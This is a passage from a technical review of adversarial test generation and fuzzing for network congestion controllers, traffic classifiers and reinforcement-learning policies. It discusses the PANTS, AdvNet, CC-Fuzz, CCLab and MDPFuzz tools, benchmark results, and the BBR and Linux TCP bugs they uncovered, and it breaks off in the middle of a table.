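A stricter approach is to write down what is physically possible and reject everything else. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) does this for traffic classifiers, which label a flow of packets as, say, a video call or a VPN connection. Unlike a controller's output, a classifier's label doesn't change the next packets it sees in these tests. Many classifiers work from summary features, such as the shortest and longest gap between packets. Standard attack methods adjust each feature separately, so they can produce a shortest gap that is longer than the longest gap, which no sequence of packets could have. Measurement-level testing has the same problem.

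PANTS starts with a real packet sequence and uses a standard attack method to find feature values that should fool the classifier. It then passes these values to a constraint solver, which checks whether any packet sequence could satisfy a set of conditions. Some conditions come from the attack, such as a particular average gap between packets. Others describe what the sender can do and the rules of the network, and PANTS never relaxes those. It adds the attack's conditions one at a time, starting with the feature that the attack changed most, and drops any that make the problem unsolvable. Finally, it runs the resulting packets through the classifier to check that they still fool it.

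For example, suppose a flow has three packets with gaps of 10, 20 and 20 ms, and the sender may add at most 20% to the total duration of 50 ms, or 10 ms. If the attack requires an average gap of 18 ms, the gaps must add up to 54 ms, which the sender can achieve by delaying its own packets by 4 ms in total. An average of 22 ms would need 16 ms of extra delay, which is over the limit, so PANTS drops that condition and tries the next.

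In the main experiments, Jin and Apostolaki let a sender delay a flow by up to 20% of its duration, insert up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the packets with dummy data. A device in the middle of the network could only delay packets. Under these limits, PANTS found a successful change for 35.3% of flows in the median case, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba, an earlier tool that learns to alter flows packet by packet.

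The experiments also show why feasibility matters when the examples are used for training. Adding feature values from the unrestricted attack to the training data didn't make the classifiers more robust. Replacing the normal data with them did, but made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary traffic. Training on the examples from PANTS improved robustness without that loss.

The same method would be hard to apply to a controller. Every action changes the packets that follow, so the solver would need a model of the network as well as a list of the sender's possible actions. Environment-level testing gets much of the same benefit with less effort because the emulator produces the packet timings, which guarantees that they are possible. Either way, the tester learns that a condition can occur but not how often it does.

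### Recorded traces, synthetic traffic and injected faults

The simplest way to get realistic conditions is to record them. Chen and colleagues took their ordinary test conditions from a set of 21 traces, 3 of which came from measurements of mobile networks. Recorded conditions have certainly occurred, but replaying them introduces biases. A small collection will contain few rare events, so researchers often fill the gaps with simulated traces, such as the other 18 in this set.

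Generative models such as NetShare learn from recorded packet sequences and generate new ones with similar statistics. This adds variety, but a model that reproduces normal traffic will produce edge cases about as rarely as normal traffic does. When Jin and Apostolaki used NetShare's output as extra training data, it was 92% to 99% less effective than the examples from PANTS at making three types of classifier more robust, and it didn't help a fourth type at all. A generative model could learn to produce difficult conditions if trained on a large collection of them, but Ahmed and colleagues say they had no such collection and built AdvNet to create one.

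Testers can also inject faults, such as a broken link, a restarted router or a delayed measurement report. These are discrete events, which a list of bandwidths describes poorly. A broken link has the same effect on a sender as zero bandwidth, but a routing controller must also detect the failure and choose another path. Faults are easy to justify as realistic because operators know many of them from past incidents, but a list of known faults is unlikely to include one that operators don't expect.

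### The case for conditions nobody has seen

Ahmed and colleagues argue that a damaging trace is useful even if similar conditions don't currently appear in deployment. Congestion control is critical infrastructure that has to work in a very wide range of networks, and nobody has recorded them all. A bug that shows up on a strange trace might also appear under more ordinary conditions. Even tiny losses can matter to developers. Ahmed and colleagues cite Meta, which works hard to catch slowdowns in its services with a median effect of just 0.14%.

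Unrealistic traces are most clearly useful for finding bugs. AdvNet found a mistake in how the Linux receiver updated its acknowledgements, which would be worth fixing even if the trace that exposed it never occurred in practice. Poor performance on a strange trace is weaker evidence that a controller's design should change, because its designers may have given up performance there to gain it in common conditions, and changing the design could make most users worse off. To decide whether that trade-off is a good one, an engineer needs to know how often the strange conditions arise, which a search for the worst case doesn't measure. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend using adversarial tests alongside realistic ones.

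## How do test generators search for failures?

The encoding determines which network conditions a test can contain, and a search algorithm selects which of them to run. Most search algorithms repeatedly generate a trace, run the controller on it, score the result and use the score to generate the next trace. The simplest algorithm generates each trace without using earlier scores.

### Random generation

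Random generation ignores earlier scores. AdvNet's version draws every number in a trace uniformly from its allowed range and continues until time runs out. If a share $p$ of all possible traces make the controller fail, the chance that $n$ random traces include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If 1% of traces cause a failure, 100 random traces have a 63% chance of including at least one that fails. If only 1 in 100,000 does, the chance falls to 0.1%, and a tester needs about 300,000 traces to raise it to 95%. AdvNet's emulator typically runs hundreds of traces in a search of an hour or two, so it would need weeks to run that many. Guided search tries to find rare failures with far fewer runs than random testing.

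### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of traces, called the population, and breeds new traces from those on which the controller performs worst. Ahmed and colleagues chose this method for most of their tests. Their program runs each trace in the population, computes its reference gap, and uses the traces with large gaps as parents.

Two-point crossover picks two random positions in a pair of parents and swaps the numbers that lie between those positions. Suppose the parents have bandwidths of 50, 50, 10, 50 and 80, 20, 80, 20 Mbps, and the cuts fall after the first and third numbers. The offspring are 50, 20, 80, 50 and 80, 50, 10, 20. Each number then has a fixed probability of mutating to a random integer within its bounds, so the first offspring might become 50, 3, 80, 50. Crossover can combine harmful patterns that arose in different traces, while mutation supplies values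 that neither parent had. Both operations produce only whole numbers because the emulator doesn't accept fractions.

Ray and Seshan's CC-Fuzz ranks its traces by score and chooses parents with a probability proportional to 1/rank, so the best trace is ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth best. The best trace also survives unchanged. The population of 500 is divided into 20 "islands" that evolve separately, and 10% of the traces migrate between islands every ten generations. This slows the spread of any one successful trace and keeps the population varied.

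In traffic mode, crossover joins the start of one trace to the end of another. Link mode has no crossover because splicing two link traces would change the fixed total of delivery opportunities and break the limits on how fast the rate may vary. Link mode uses mutation instead, which picks a random moment and redistributes the opportunities on one side of it.

The score can also make the results easier to read. Ray and Seshan subtract points for each competing packet in a traffic trace, and again for each one the router drops. The search therefore tends towards the smallest burst that still causes the failure, which lets an engineer quickly see which packets matter. Link traces proved harder to understand, even though the tool can smooth their timings between generations to remove irrelevant variation.

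A genetic algorithm tends to keep finding the same fault. In CC-Fuzz, for example, the search usually converges until most traces trigger the performance bug that is easiest to induce. To find the next bug, the tester has to fix the first one and rerun the search, or change the score to penalise traces that trigger it.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to all the traces scored so far, whereas a genetic algorithm makes no further use of traces it drops from the population. For an untested trace, the surrogate predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A prediction takes much less time than an emulated run, so the program can compare many candidates and run only the most promising.

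Ahmed and colleagues' surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They choose the next trace to run with a second formula, the acquisition function, which favours traces with a high predicted score, high uncertainty or both. For example, suppose trace A has a predicted score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and trace B has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the formula adds the two numbers, B is chosen because its total is 0.7 and A's is 0.65. A is predicted to be worse for the controller, but running B gives the surrogate more information and might reveal a much higher score.

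They also tried $\epsilon$-greedy search, which needs no surrogate. With probability $\epsilon$ it generated a random trace, and otherwise it mutated one of the ten best traces found so far.

### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

The methods described so far generate a whole trace and get one score for it. Reinforcement learning can instead train a reactive adversary, like CCLab's, that is rewarded after every step, with a higher reward the worse the controller does. This frequent feedback helps the adversary learn which change made the controller do worse, which a single score for a 60-second trace doesn't show.

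AdvNet's scoring made this method hard to use because Ahmed and colleagues couldn't reliably keep the target and reference runs synchronized. For example, the adversary might cut the bandwidth because the target's queue is full. If the reference is a fraction of a second behind and its queue is still empty, the same cut tests a different condition, and the difference between their results gives the adversary misleading feedback. In practice, this made the learning unstable. The adversary could instead react to the target alone, with the recorded trace replayed to the reference afterwards, but then it would receive a score only after the run rather than at each step.

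The reward for CCLab's adversary depends only on the controller under attack and a delay baseline measured beforehand, so there is no second run to synchronise. A 2019 workshop paper, on which Ahmed and colleagues built, also trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. It compared controllers with a model of optimal behaviour, in simulation. The synchronisation problem is therefore specific to comparisons between live programs, and Ahmed and colleagues think it could probably be overcome. They preferred a design that makes it easy to plug in a new protocol.

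### MDPFuzz

A fuzzer for ordinary software keeps inputs that reach new code. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) looked for an equivalent for trained policies. They tested policies for simulated driving, aircraft collision avoidance, a group of cooperating agents and a walking robot, but no network controllers. Their fuzzer treats the policy as a black box and uses only the states and rewards from each run.

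A test case in MDPFuzz is an initial state, such as the positions of all the cars on a road. The fuzzer changes nothing after the run starts, because altering a scene halfway through could produce a sequence of events that would not happen on a real road. An environment trace is similar in network testing, since the tester fixes it before the run and the rest follows from the controller's decisions.

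The fuzzer first samples a pool of random initial states and measures the sensitivity of each. It runs the policy from state $s$, runs it again from a slightly changed state $s + \Delta s$, and compares the total rewards $r$ and $r_\Delta$:

$$E(s) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert}.$$

If changing a state by 0.1 reduces the reward from 100 to 70, the state's sensitivity is 300. If the same change to another state reduces the reward only to 98, that state's sensitivity is 20. The fuzzer picks states for mutation in proportion to their sensitivity, so from a pool of these two it would pick the first 94% of the time. This assumes that a failure is more likely to be near a state where small changes already make a large difference.

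The second measurement is coverage, which estimates how familiar a run looks. Comparing each new run with every stored one would be slow. In a driving test with 1,000 stored runs, it took 54 seconds per comparison. Pang and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to the states already seen and calculate how dense it is along the new run. For a run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{M-1}$, the density is

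$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one. The formula relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Two Gaussian mixture models supply the densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves (ten in the published settings) fitted to the data. The program updates the curves incrementally instead of refitting them after every run, so the calculation takes about a quarter of a second however many runs came before.

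Take a run of only three states, with $p(s_0) = 0.5$, $p(s_0, s_1) = 0.1$, $p(s_1) = 0.4$ and $p(s_1, s_2) = 0.02$. Then

$$d = 0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} \times \frac{0.02}{0.4} = 0.005.$$

A low density means that the fuzzer has seen few runs like this one.

After mutating a state and running the policy from it, the fuzzer records the new state as a failure if the policy crashed. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if the run's density was below a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.01. A run below this threshold counts as new, as the three-state run above would. In an illustration from Pang and colleagues, a run with a density of 0.008 enters the pool and the mixture models adjust to include it, which raises its density to 0.048. A similar run would then no longer count as new, and the fuzzer would keep it only if it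 earned less reward.

MDPFuzz found 598 crashes across five policies in 12-hour searches. Pang and colleagues also reported that it found more crashes than a version without the coverage measure. Other researchers later checked this claim.

### Novelty, variety and difficulty

Later fuzzers replaced the mixture models with other signals. CureFuzz uses curiosity, a technique for training game-playing agents described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict its output on the states seen so far. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar states, so the size of the error serves as a measure of novelty. In principle, a powerful enough second network could copy the first perfectly, and the signal would vanish. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which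 introduced CureFuzz, reports that the fuzzer became less effective when the researchers removed the curiosity signal. They tested it on two driving policies and an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

Kang and colleagues describe three more methods. SeqDivFuzz compares each run in progress with earlier ones and stops it if it looks too similar, which leaves more time for unusual runs. QDFuzz, a "quality diversity" method, searches for damaging tests that differ from one another in how the policy behaves. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of generator best known for producing images. It first learns what normal runs look like, and further training rewards it for generating tests that end in unfamiliar states.

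All of these methods need some signal from runs that didn't fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a well-trained policy may not provide one. In a standard task where a cart balances a pole, every successful run earns exactly the same reward, so the reward can't show which successes were nearly failures.

Prior Random Testing uses knowledge of the task to choose tests. The tester names the values that make the task hardest, such as a high starting speed, and the method tries those first. It then places each new test far from the previous ones, because a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. For example, if earlier tests on a scale from 0 to 1 used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next would be at or near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2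 from its nearest neighbours.

Lin and colleagues report that this more than halved the testing effort compared with random testing. For a congestion controller, an engineer could presumably list some difficult values too, such as a very small buffer size. But the method can only prioritise difficulties that somebody has thought of, and the most damaging network traces often depend on timing, which is harder to specify as a list of extreme values.

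### Does guidance find more failures?

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one of its four tasks, the pool of initial states to mutate stored references instead of copies. Each run changed these states, so the pool filled with final states, and mutating those was likely to produce very short runs. The sensitivity calculation for the same task ignored the perturbed state. In the walking-robot task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

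Three of the four tasks also lacked the code for the comparison without coverage. In the fourth, the program still calculated the coverage and then ignored it, which wasted the time that the simpler version should have saved. After Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and wrote the missing comparisons, the version without coverage found more failures in every task except driving.

They then reimplemented both versions from the published description and tested them on seven tasks, with random testing as a baseline. The new tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi around a grid. They ran 5,000 tests with each method and repeated the comparison with five random seeds, or three for the CARLA driving simulator. Both fuzzers beat random testing on every task except the spacecraft landing, where they tied with it. The version without coverage always found at least as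 many failures as the full one. By the end of the search, it had found 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA.

Every method ran the same number of tests, so this result doesn't depend on how long coverage takes to calculate. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time, except in CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. None of the thresholds tested, and none of twenty combinations of the other settings, justified the extra computation.

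The coverage formula may be part of the reason. It multiplies one fraction for every step, so small differences compound over a long run. If the fractions are all 0.9, a run of 100 states multiplies the initial density by about 0.00003. If they are all 1.1, the factor is about 12,500. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most coverage values were close to either zero or infinity, which makes it hard to distinguish a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one. The original code capped each fraction at 1, a limit the published formula didn't include.

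The tie in the spacecraft task suggests a different weakness. The policy failed on only about 0.5% of inputs, and these failures were concentrated in certain regions, which the fuzzers should have been able to exploit but didn't. Mazouni and Gotlieb discovered the concentration by testing four million evenly spaced inputs. They had first suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would have left no pattern to guide the search.

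### A benchmark of six methods

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a broader comparison. They ran MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz and random testing for 12 hours on each of three simulated tasks, five times each. The tasks were MountainCar (the underpowered car on a hill), BipedalWalker (the two-legged robot) and CARLA. None of them simulates a network. The policies under test failed on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random inputs respectively. Kang and colleagues chose policies with low failure rates so that failures would be hard to find, and they counted only crashes that a separate validation policy avoided.

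The table gives the average number of crashes and the number of groups into which a clustering program sorted them by the policy's behaviour.

| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Behaviour groups, BipedalWalker | Behaviour groups, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
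| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, but this isn't evidence that its coverage measure works well. Kang and colleagues used an updated version because the replication had shown that simpler rules often worked better, and they credit the updated version's success to lightweight, fast guidance.

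Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks, ahead of four methods with much more elaborate guidance, mainly because it is faster. On BipedalWalker, it completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, compared with 87,000 for CureFuzz and 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time on coverage calculations. Some of the guidance did improve the yield of each test. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests caused a crash, compared with 1.8% of random tests, but QDFuzz ran fewer than a third as many tests. On MountainCar, MDPFuzz's higher yield slightly outweighed its lower speed, and it finished 2% ahead of random testing.

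CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early because they discard starting inputs aggressively. They ran out of inputs within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. In every BipedalWalker search, CureFuzz started with 1,000 inputs and found exactly 1,000 crashes, so it may have discarded each input after one crash. Its poor result therefore reflects how it manages inputs as much as how well curiosity guides the search.

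In CARLA, random testing took about 18 seconds per test on average, so time spent choosing the next test mattered much less. MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and G-Model all beat random testing on average, but the averages are unstable. Over five searches, the standard deviation was 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, compared with less than 5% for random testing. A tester who can run only one search might do worse with QDFuzz than with random inputs.

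Crash counts are also a misleading measure of how many separate faults a fuzzer has found. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if they differ in the starting input or in the path that led to the crash. MDPFuzz found nearly 12,000 distinct crashes on BipedalWalker by this rule, but they fell into only about 13 behaviour groups. The robots in one sampled group all fell forwards after losing their footing at low speed, and those in another all fell backwards. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into 2 groups, probably the lowest number the clustering can return, while random testing's 157 crashes covered about 6. Much like CC-Fuzz, MDPFuzz found many examples of few weaknesses.

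Varied inputs don't guarantee varied failures either. SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker came from 8 groups of starting conditions, compared with 2 for every other method, but showed only 2 kinds of behaviour. No method led on every measure of diversity. The starting inputs that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one designed for diversity. That seems sensible, although different starting inputs can still expose the same fault.

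### The evidence from networks

The most direct evidence for network controllers comes from AdvNet. Ahmed and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm and random generation an hour each on twenty pairs of target and reference, drawn from BBR, Cubic, HighSpeed, Reno and Vegas. They repeated the comparison with three weightings of throughput and delay. The genetic algorithm's scores were 23% higher on average. In two-hour searches, they found no clear winner among the genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation and $\epsilon$-greedy search. They used the genetic algorithm for their remaining tests because its average was slightly higher.

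These results fit the pattern in the benchmark fairly well. Emulated network runs are slow, like CARLA runs, so choosing even modestly better traces is worth some extra computation. Three quite different algorithms nearly tied, which suggests that whether a generator uses past scores matters more than how it uses them. A packet-level simulator that runs many quick tests in parallel is closer to MountainCar, where random testing was hard to beat. Ray and Seshan didn't report a comparison with random generation for CC-Fuzz, so it is unclear how much its genetic algorithm contributed.

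However, AdvNet reports the score of the single worst trace, while the benchmark counts failures. A method could find one very bad trace without finding many different ones, as MDPFuzz's results in CARLA suggest. The AdvNet comparison also used only hand-written controllers. A learned controller may fail under small, scattered sets of conditions, with no gradual worsening of scores leading up to each failure, and guidance would then help less.

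### When the worst trace is partly luck

Emulated runs vary, so each score is partly noise. Suppose a search tries 100 traces that all have a true score of 0.5, and measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the highest observed score will be about 0.75. The tester will report a trace that seems to reduce the controller's performance by three quarters, although it is no worse than the other 99. A second run of that trace will probably score near 0.5. The exaggeration grows with the number of traces, and with 1,000 the highest observed score would be about 0.82.

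Noise also misdirects the search as it runs, because a genetic algorithm builds new traces from ones that scored well by chance as readily as from harmful ones. CC-Fuzz avoids this by using a simulator that gives the same result every time, with a fixed random seed for any controller that makes random choices. In an emulator, averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. Averaging five runs of each trace would lower the noise in the example to about 0.045 and the best observed score to about 0.61, but the search would need five times as many runs.

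AdvNet originally returned the trace with the highest observed score. When Ahmed and colleagues tested these traces again, the scores were significantly lower on average than during the search, so they added a selection stage. This stage reruns the 25 traces with the highest scores and discards the half with the lowest average so far. It repeats this with the remaining traces until no more than five are left, then keeps running those until its time is up. AdvNet then returns the trace with the highest average. Getting from 25 traces to the last few takes only about 45 evaluations, and most of the remaining time goes to the traces that might be the worst.

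Repeated elimination was chosen after a simulation compared several procedures on 50 imaginary traces whose true scores were known. It did better than dividing the runs equally, and better than an established statistical method that gives more runs to traces with uncertain scores. That method needs at least two runs of every trace to estimate uncertainty, so it did badly when few runs were available.

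The selection stage takes time away from the search. Ahmed and colleagues tested shares from 0% to 50% of the total time and got the best results with 10%, or six minutes of a one-hour search. They report a 26% improvement over the baseline, which is about as large as the genetic algorithm's advantage over random generation, although the figures come from different experiments. Carefully retesting candidates may therefore help as much as a better search algorithm, and it is much simpler to add.

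Running the repetitions in parallel saves time but introduces another error. In AdvNet's emulator, each run needs three processor cores, and average throughput fell gradually as more runs shared the machine, even when every run had its own cores. Low throughput caused by a busy machine can therefore look like a weakness in the controller during the search. Ahmed and colleagues chose five simultaneous runs of each trace, but this did only slightly better than a single run. They always measure the final trace with nothing else running.

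Fuzzers that record crashes instead of scores have a similar problem. If chance alone causes a crash in 1% of otherwise harmless tests, a search of 2,000 tests will report about 20 crashes that probably won't happen again. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random choices in the walking and landing tasks so that each test would always give the same result, but they knew of no way to do this completely in CARLA, where other vehicles turn in random directions at junctions. Repeating each crashing test several more times shows which crashes depend on the test conditions and which were mostly due to chance.

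## What have tests of congestion, video and routing controllers found?

Most of the published failures come from hand-written congestion controllers, which are the baseline for judging learned ones. Engineers have studied Reno, Cubic and BBR for years, so a search program that finds a new fault in one of them within hours is probably working. Without this baseline, a tester might blame machine learning for a weakness that hand-written controllers share.

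### How BBR came to a permanent stop

Ray and Seshan ran CC-Fuzz against simulated versions of BBR, Cubic and Reno on a link with an average rate of 12 Mbps and a propagation delay of 20 ms. After a few generations, the search produced traces on which BBR slowed down and never recovered. Reno and Cubic worked normally on these traces, so the link was still usable.

The fault lies in how BBR measures bandwidth. BBR works in cycles of eight rounds, each lasting about one round-trip time. It sends at 1.25 times its current bandwidth estimate in the first round to check for spare capacity, at 0.75 times the estimate in the second, and at the estimate in the other six. It takes one measurement per round and uses the highest of the last ten as its estimate, so a single low measurement does not lower the estimate.

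To time a round, the sender keeps a running count of the data delivered so far and stores the current count with each packet it sends. A round ends when an acknowledgement arrives for a packet whose stored count is higher than the count at the start of the round. Normally, this means that the packet left after the round began. The stall develops as follows:

1. A packet is lost, and so is the copy that the sender transmits to replace it. The sender waits for its retransmission timer to expire, which takes at least a second in the simulator.
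2. When the timer expires, the sender transmits the missing packet again. It also resends several recent packets whose acknowledgements are still on their way back. Those packets weren't lost, so the copies are unnecessary.
3. Each time it resends a packet, the sender overwrites the stored count with the current one.
4. The acknowledgement for an original packet now arrives, just after its copy has left. The stored count looks recent, so BBR ends the round too early and calculates a bandwidth that is far too low.
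5. The same thing happens with the next packet, and the next. After ten false measurements, no true one is left among the last ten.
6. BBR now sends very slowly. Receivers often delay their acknowledgements slightly, and at such a low rate the delay reduces the next measurement further. BBR slows down again, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

Suppose the true bandwidth is 12 Mbps and each false measurement is 0.5 Mbps. BBR still uses 12 Mbps after nine false measurements, so a test that produced only nine would show almost nothing wrong. After the tenth, BBR's estimate drops to 0.5 Mbps.

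Ray and Seshan tried a fix in which BBR briefly slows down after a timeout to measure the minimum round-trip time. This lets the outstanding acknowledgements arrive before BBR resends anything. Throughput fell a little, but the permanent stall disappeared. They found the fault in the simulator's version of BBR and suggest that it may be the same problem someone had reported on the BBR developers' forum.

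CC-Fuzz also rediscovered an attack on Reno that researchers had described in 2003, which is a useful check on its search method. In this attack, short bursts of competing traffic cause the same packet to be lost each time Reno resends it. Reno doubles its waiting time after each failure, so a few well-timed bursts can keep it nearly idle for a whole five-second run. When Ray and Seshan changed the score to reward delay, CC-Fuzz found traffic that filled the queue just before BBR started, so BBR never measured the round-trip time of the empty path.

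### Seventeen Linux controllers

Ahmed and colleagues tested real code on a larger scale, using AdvNet to compare the 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel. In each search, AdvNet had two hours to find a trace on which one controller did worse than another. The team ran 544 searches, covering all 272 ordered pairs under two weightings (throughput alone, and throughput and delay equally). AdvNet succeeded in 448 of them (82%), and every controller did substantially worse than at least one other controller.

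The gaps in the 448 successes vary greatly in size, and one fault can produce many of them, so 448 is not a count of faults. When only throughput counted, BBR scored above 0.8 against all 16 rivals because of one fault, the Linux bug that makes TCP stop sending.

AdvNet triggered this bug by keeping the latency high for about a second and then cutting it sharply. Later packets overtook earlier ones, and the sender wrongly marked one of the late packets as lost and resent it. The original arrived first, followed by the copy. The receiver then failed to update its acknowledgements correctly and kept requesting a packet it already had. Eventually the sender's timer expired. A packet capture confirmed that the supposedly missing packet had reached the kernel. The faulty code is in the receiver, not BBR, but BBR made this sequence possible by spacing out its packets instead of sending them in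 bursts. AdvNet couldn't reproduce the bug on a newer kernel from BBR's developers.

Both this bug and the stall in CC-Fuzz begin when the sender resends a packet unnecessarily. Retransmission is rare in ordinary tests, so they can easily miss faults in how it interacts with the rest of the controller.

The second kernel problem appeared when BBR and Cubic shared a link. Both worked as expected for 40 to 80 seconds. Then one of them began to send a single packet at a time, waiting for each acknowledgement before sending the next, and did so until the run ended 25 to 60 seconds later. With 1,500-byte packets and a round-trip time of 50 ms, this limits throughput to about 0.24 Mbps. BBR's developers agreed that the conditions were problematic. CC-Fuzz could not have found this fault because its runs lasted only about five seconds.

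AdvNet also compared versions 1 and 3 of BBR. Ahmed and colleagues report that version 1 achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3 under some conditions, but they don't describe those conditions or explain the cause. They show a trace on which version 3 stays slow for the whole run while Cubic quickly reaches a high rate. In a longer run, version 3 gradually caught up, so the size of such a gap depends partly on when the test ends. Switching to the packet scheduler that BBR's developers recommend made no difference.

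The versions also differed when they shared a link with Cubic. In one set of conditions, Cubic got 12 times the throughput of version 1, but version 3 got 11.6 times the throughput of Cubic. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the faults already described, so it may mostly reflect which of the two flows happened to collapse, rather than a change from a timid controller to an aggressive one.

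### When a second path makes things worse

In the multipath tests, AdvNet found violations of the "do no harm" rule in all four of the kernel's multipath controllers. One controller, Balia, had 85.5% lower throughput with two links than with one. The receiver had delayed an acknowledgement by about 40 ms, and Balia cut its rate sharply on both links in response, although one link still had plenty of bandwidth.

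DChannel's slowdown has a different cause. It sends small packets, such as those that open a connection, over the low-latency channel, which takes 3 ms each way in the trace where the slowdown occurred. The sender therefore measures short round-trip times and sets its retransmission timer to about 200 ms, the minimum in Linux. The large data packets then go over the high-bandwidth channel, which has a round-trip time of 240 ms. The timer expires before their acknowledgements arrive, so the sender treats the packets as lost and slows down. Throughput was three times worse than with the high-bandwidth channel alone. Adjusting the DChannel parameter that controls how many packets use the low-latency channel reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

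### Two learned controllers with a distorted measurement

CCLab is the most direct comparison of learned and hand-written congestion controllers. In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues distorted the minimum round-trip time seen by Orca, Canopy, BBR and Vegas by up to 50%. They trained an adversary for each controller on 4 of the 18 simulated traces and tested it on the other 14, running each trace three times. They repeated the experiment on the three traces from mobile networks. The buffer held twice the data needed to fill the path.

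The table gives the average utilisation. The random errors come from the same range as the adversary's distortions, apparently ±50%.

| Controller | Undisturbed | Random errors | Adversary | Loss to adversary (points) | Loss on mobile traces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 81.4% | 83.8% | 73.7% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Canopy | 94.3% | 93.4% | 91.7% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| BBR | 81.5% | 72.6% | 66.8% | 14.7 | 7.0 |
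| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.0% | 60.3% | 10.6 | 11.5 |

The learned controllers lost less in both sets of traces. BBR lost nearly 9 points to random errors alone, more than half of what it lost to the adversary, though its delay also fell. BBR uses the minimum round-trip time directly, whereas a learned policy can give it less weight and rely on other measurements. The result may therefore reflect how much each design depends on this one measurement. An adversary that distorted measurements of throughput or packet loss could change the ranking.

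The small differences are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues report averages over three runs without their spread, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. On the mobile traces, for example, Canopy's utilisation rose from 91.2% to 92.6% when an adversary distorted its measurement by up to 5%. On the simulated traces, Orca's 95th-percentile delay rose from 12.5 ms to 19.0 ms with 5% distortion but only to 16.8 ms with 50%.

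### Six controllers and six damaging traces

In the second experiment, the adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps, within the smoothness limit described earlier. The experiment tested Orca, Canopy and four hand-written controllers: Cubic, Vegas, Illinois (which combines loss and delay signals) and LP (designed for low-priority background transfers). It did not include BBR.

Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each controller, kept each adversary's most damaging trace, and ran all six controllers on all six traces three times. The first row below gives each controller's results on ten random traces within the same limits. Each cell shows utilisation in per cent and average queueing delay in milliseconds. Bold marks the lowest utilisation in each column.

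| Trace built against | Orca | Canopy | Cubic | Vegas | Illinois | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 95.6 / 12.7 | 89.7 / 17.1 | 94.5 / 12.3 | 65.2 / 2.2 | 98.7 / 15.4 | 85.6 / 6.8 |
| Orca | 85.5 / 61.5 | 87.7 / 68.9 | 95.4 / 51.3 | 66.7 / 26.3 | 95.8 / 55.2 | 90.5 / 41.0 |
| Canopy | 90.1 / 15.6 | **82.7** / 17.8 | 76.7 / 13.1 | 50.0 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 14.9 | **56.0** / 10.4 |
| Cubic | 85.5 / 72.4 | 88.5 / 79.5 | 86.8 / 43.9 | 50.1 / 17.2 | 90.1 / 46.1 | 80.2 / 33.2 |
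| Vegas | 90.9 / 18.5 | 84.8 / 20.1 | **75.7** / 15.4 | **48.4** / 7.5 | **80.3** / 15.7 | 61.8 / 13.1 |
| Illinois | **83.5** / 22.4 | 85.4 / 25.2 | 81.0 / 19.8 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 83.6 / 20.8 | 72.8 / 15.5 |
| LP | 93.4 / 17.4 | 85.3 / 20.5 | 87.1 / 14.2 | 54.3 / 5.6 | 92.4 / 17.4 | 75.4 / 10.3 |

Chen and colleagues compare each controller's lowest utilisation with its utilisation on random traces. Utilisation fell by 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, both learned controllers, and by 17 to 30 for the hand-written ones. They conclude that learned controllers are more robust.

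### The search missed the worst traces

Four of the six lowest results came from a trace built against a different controller, so not every adversary found the worst conditions for its own target.

| Controller | Loss on its own adversary's trace (points) | Largest loss on any trace (points) | Source of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
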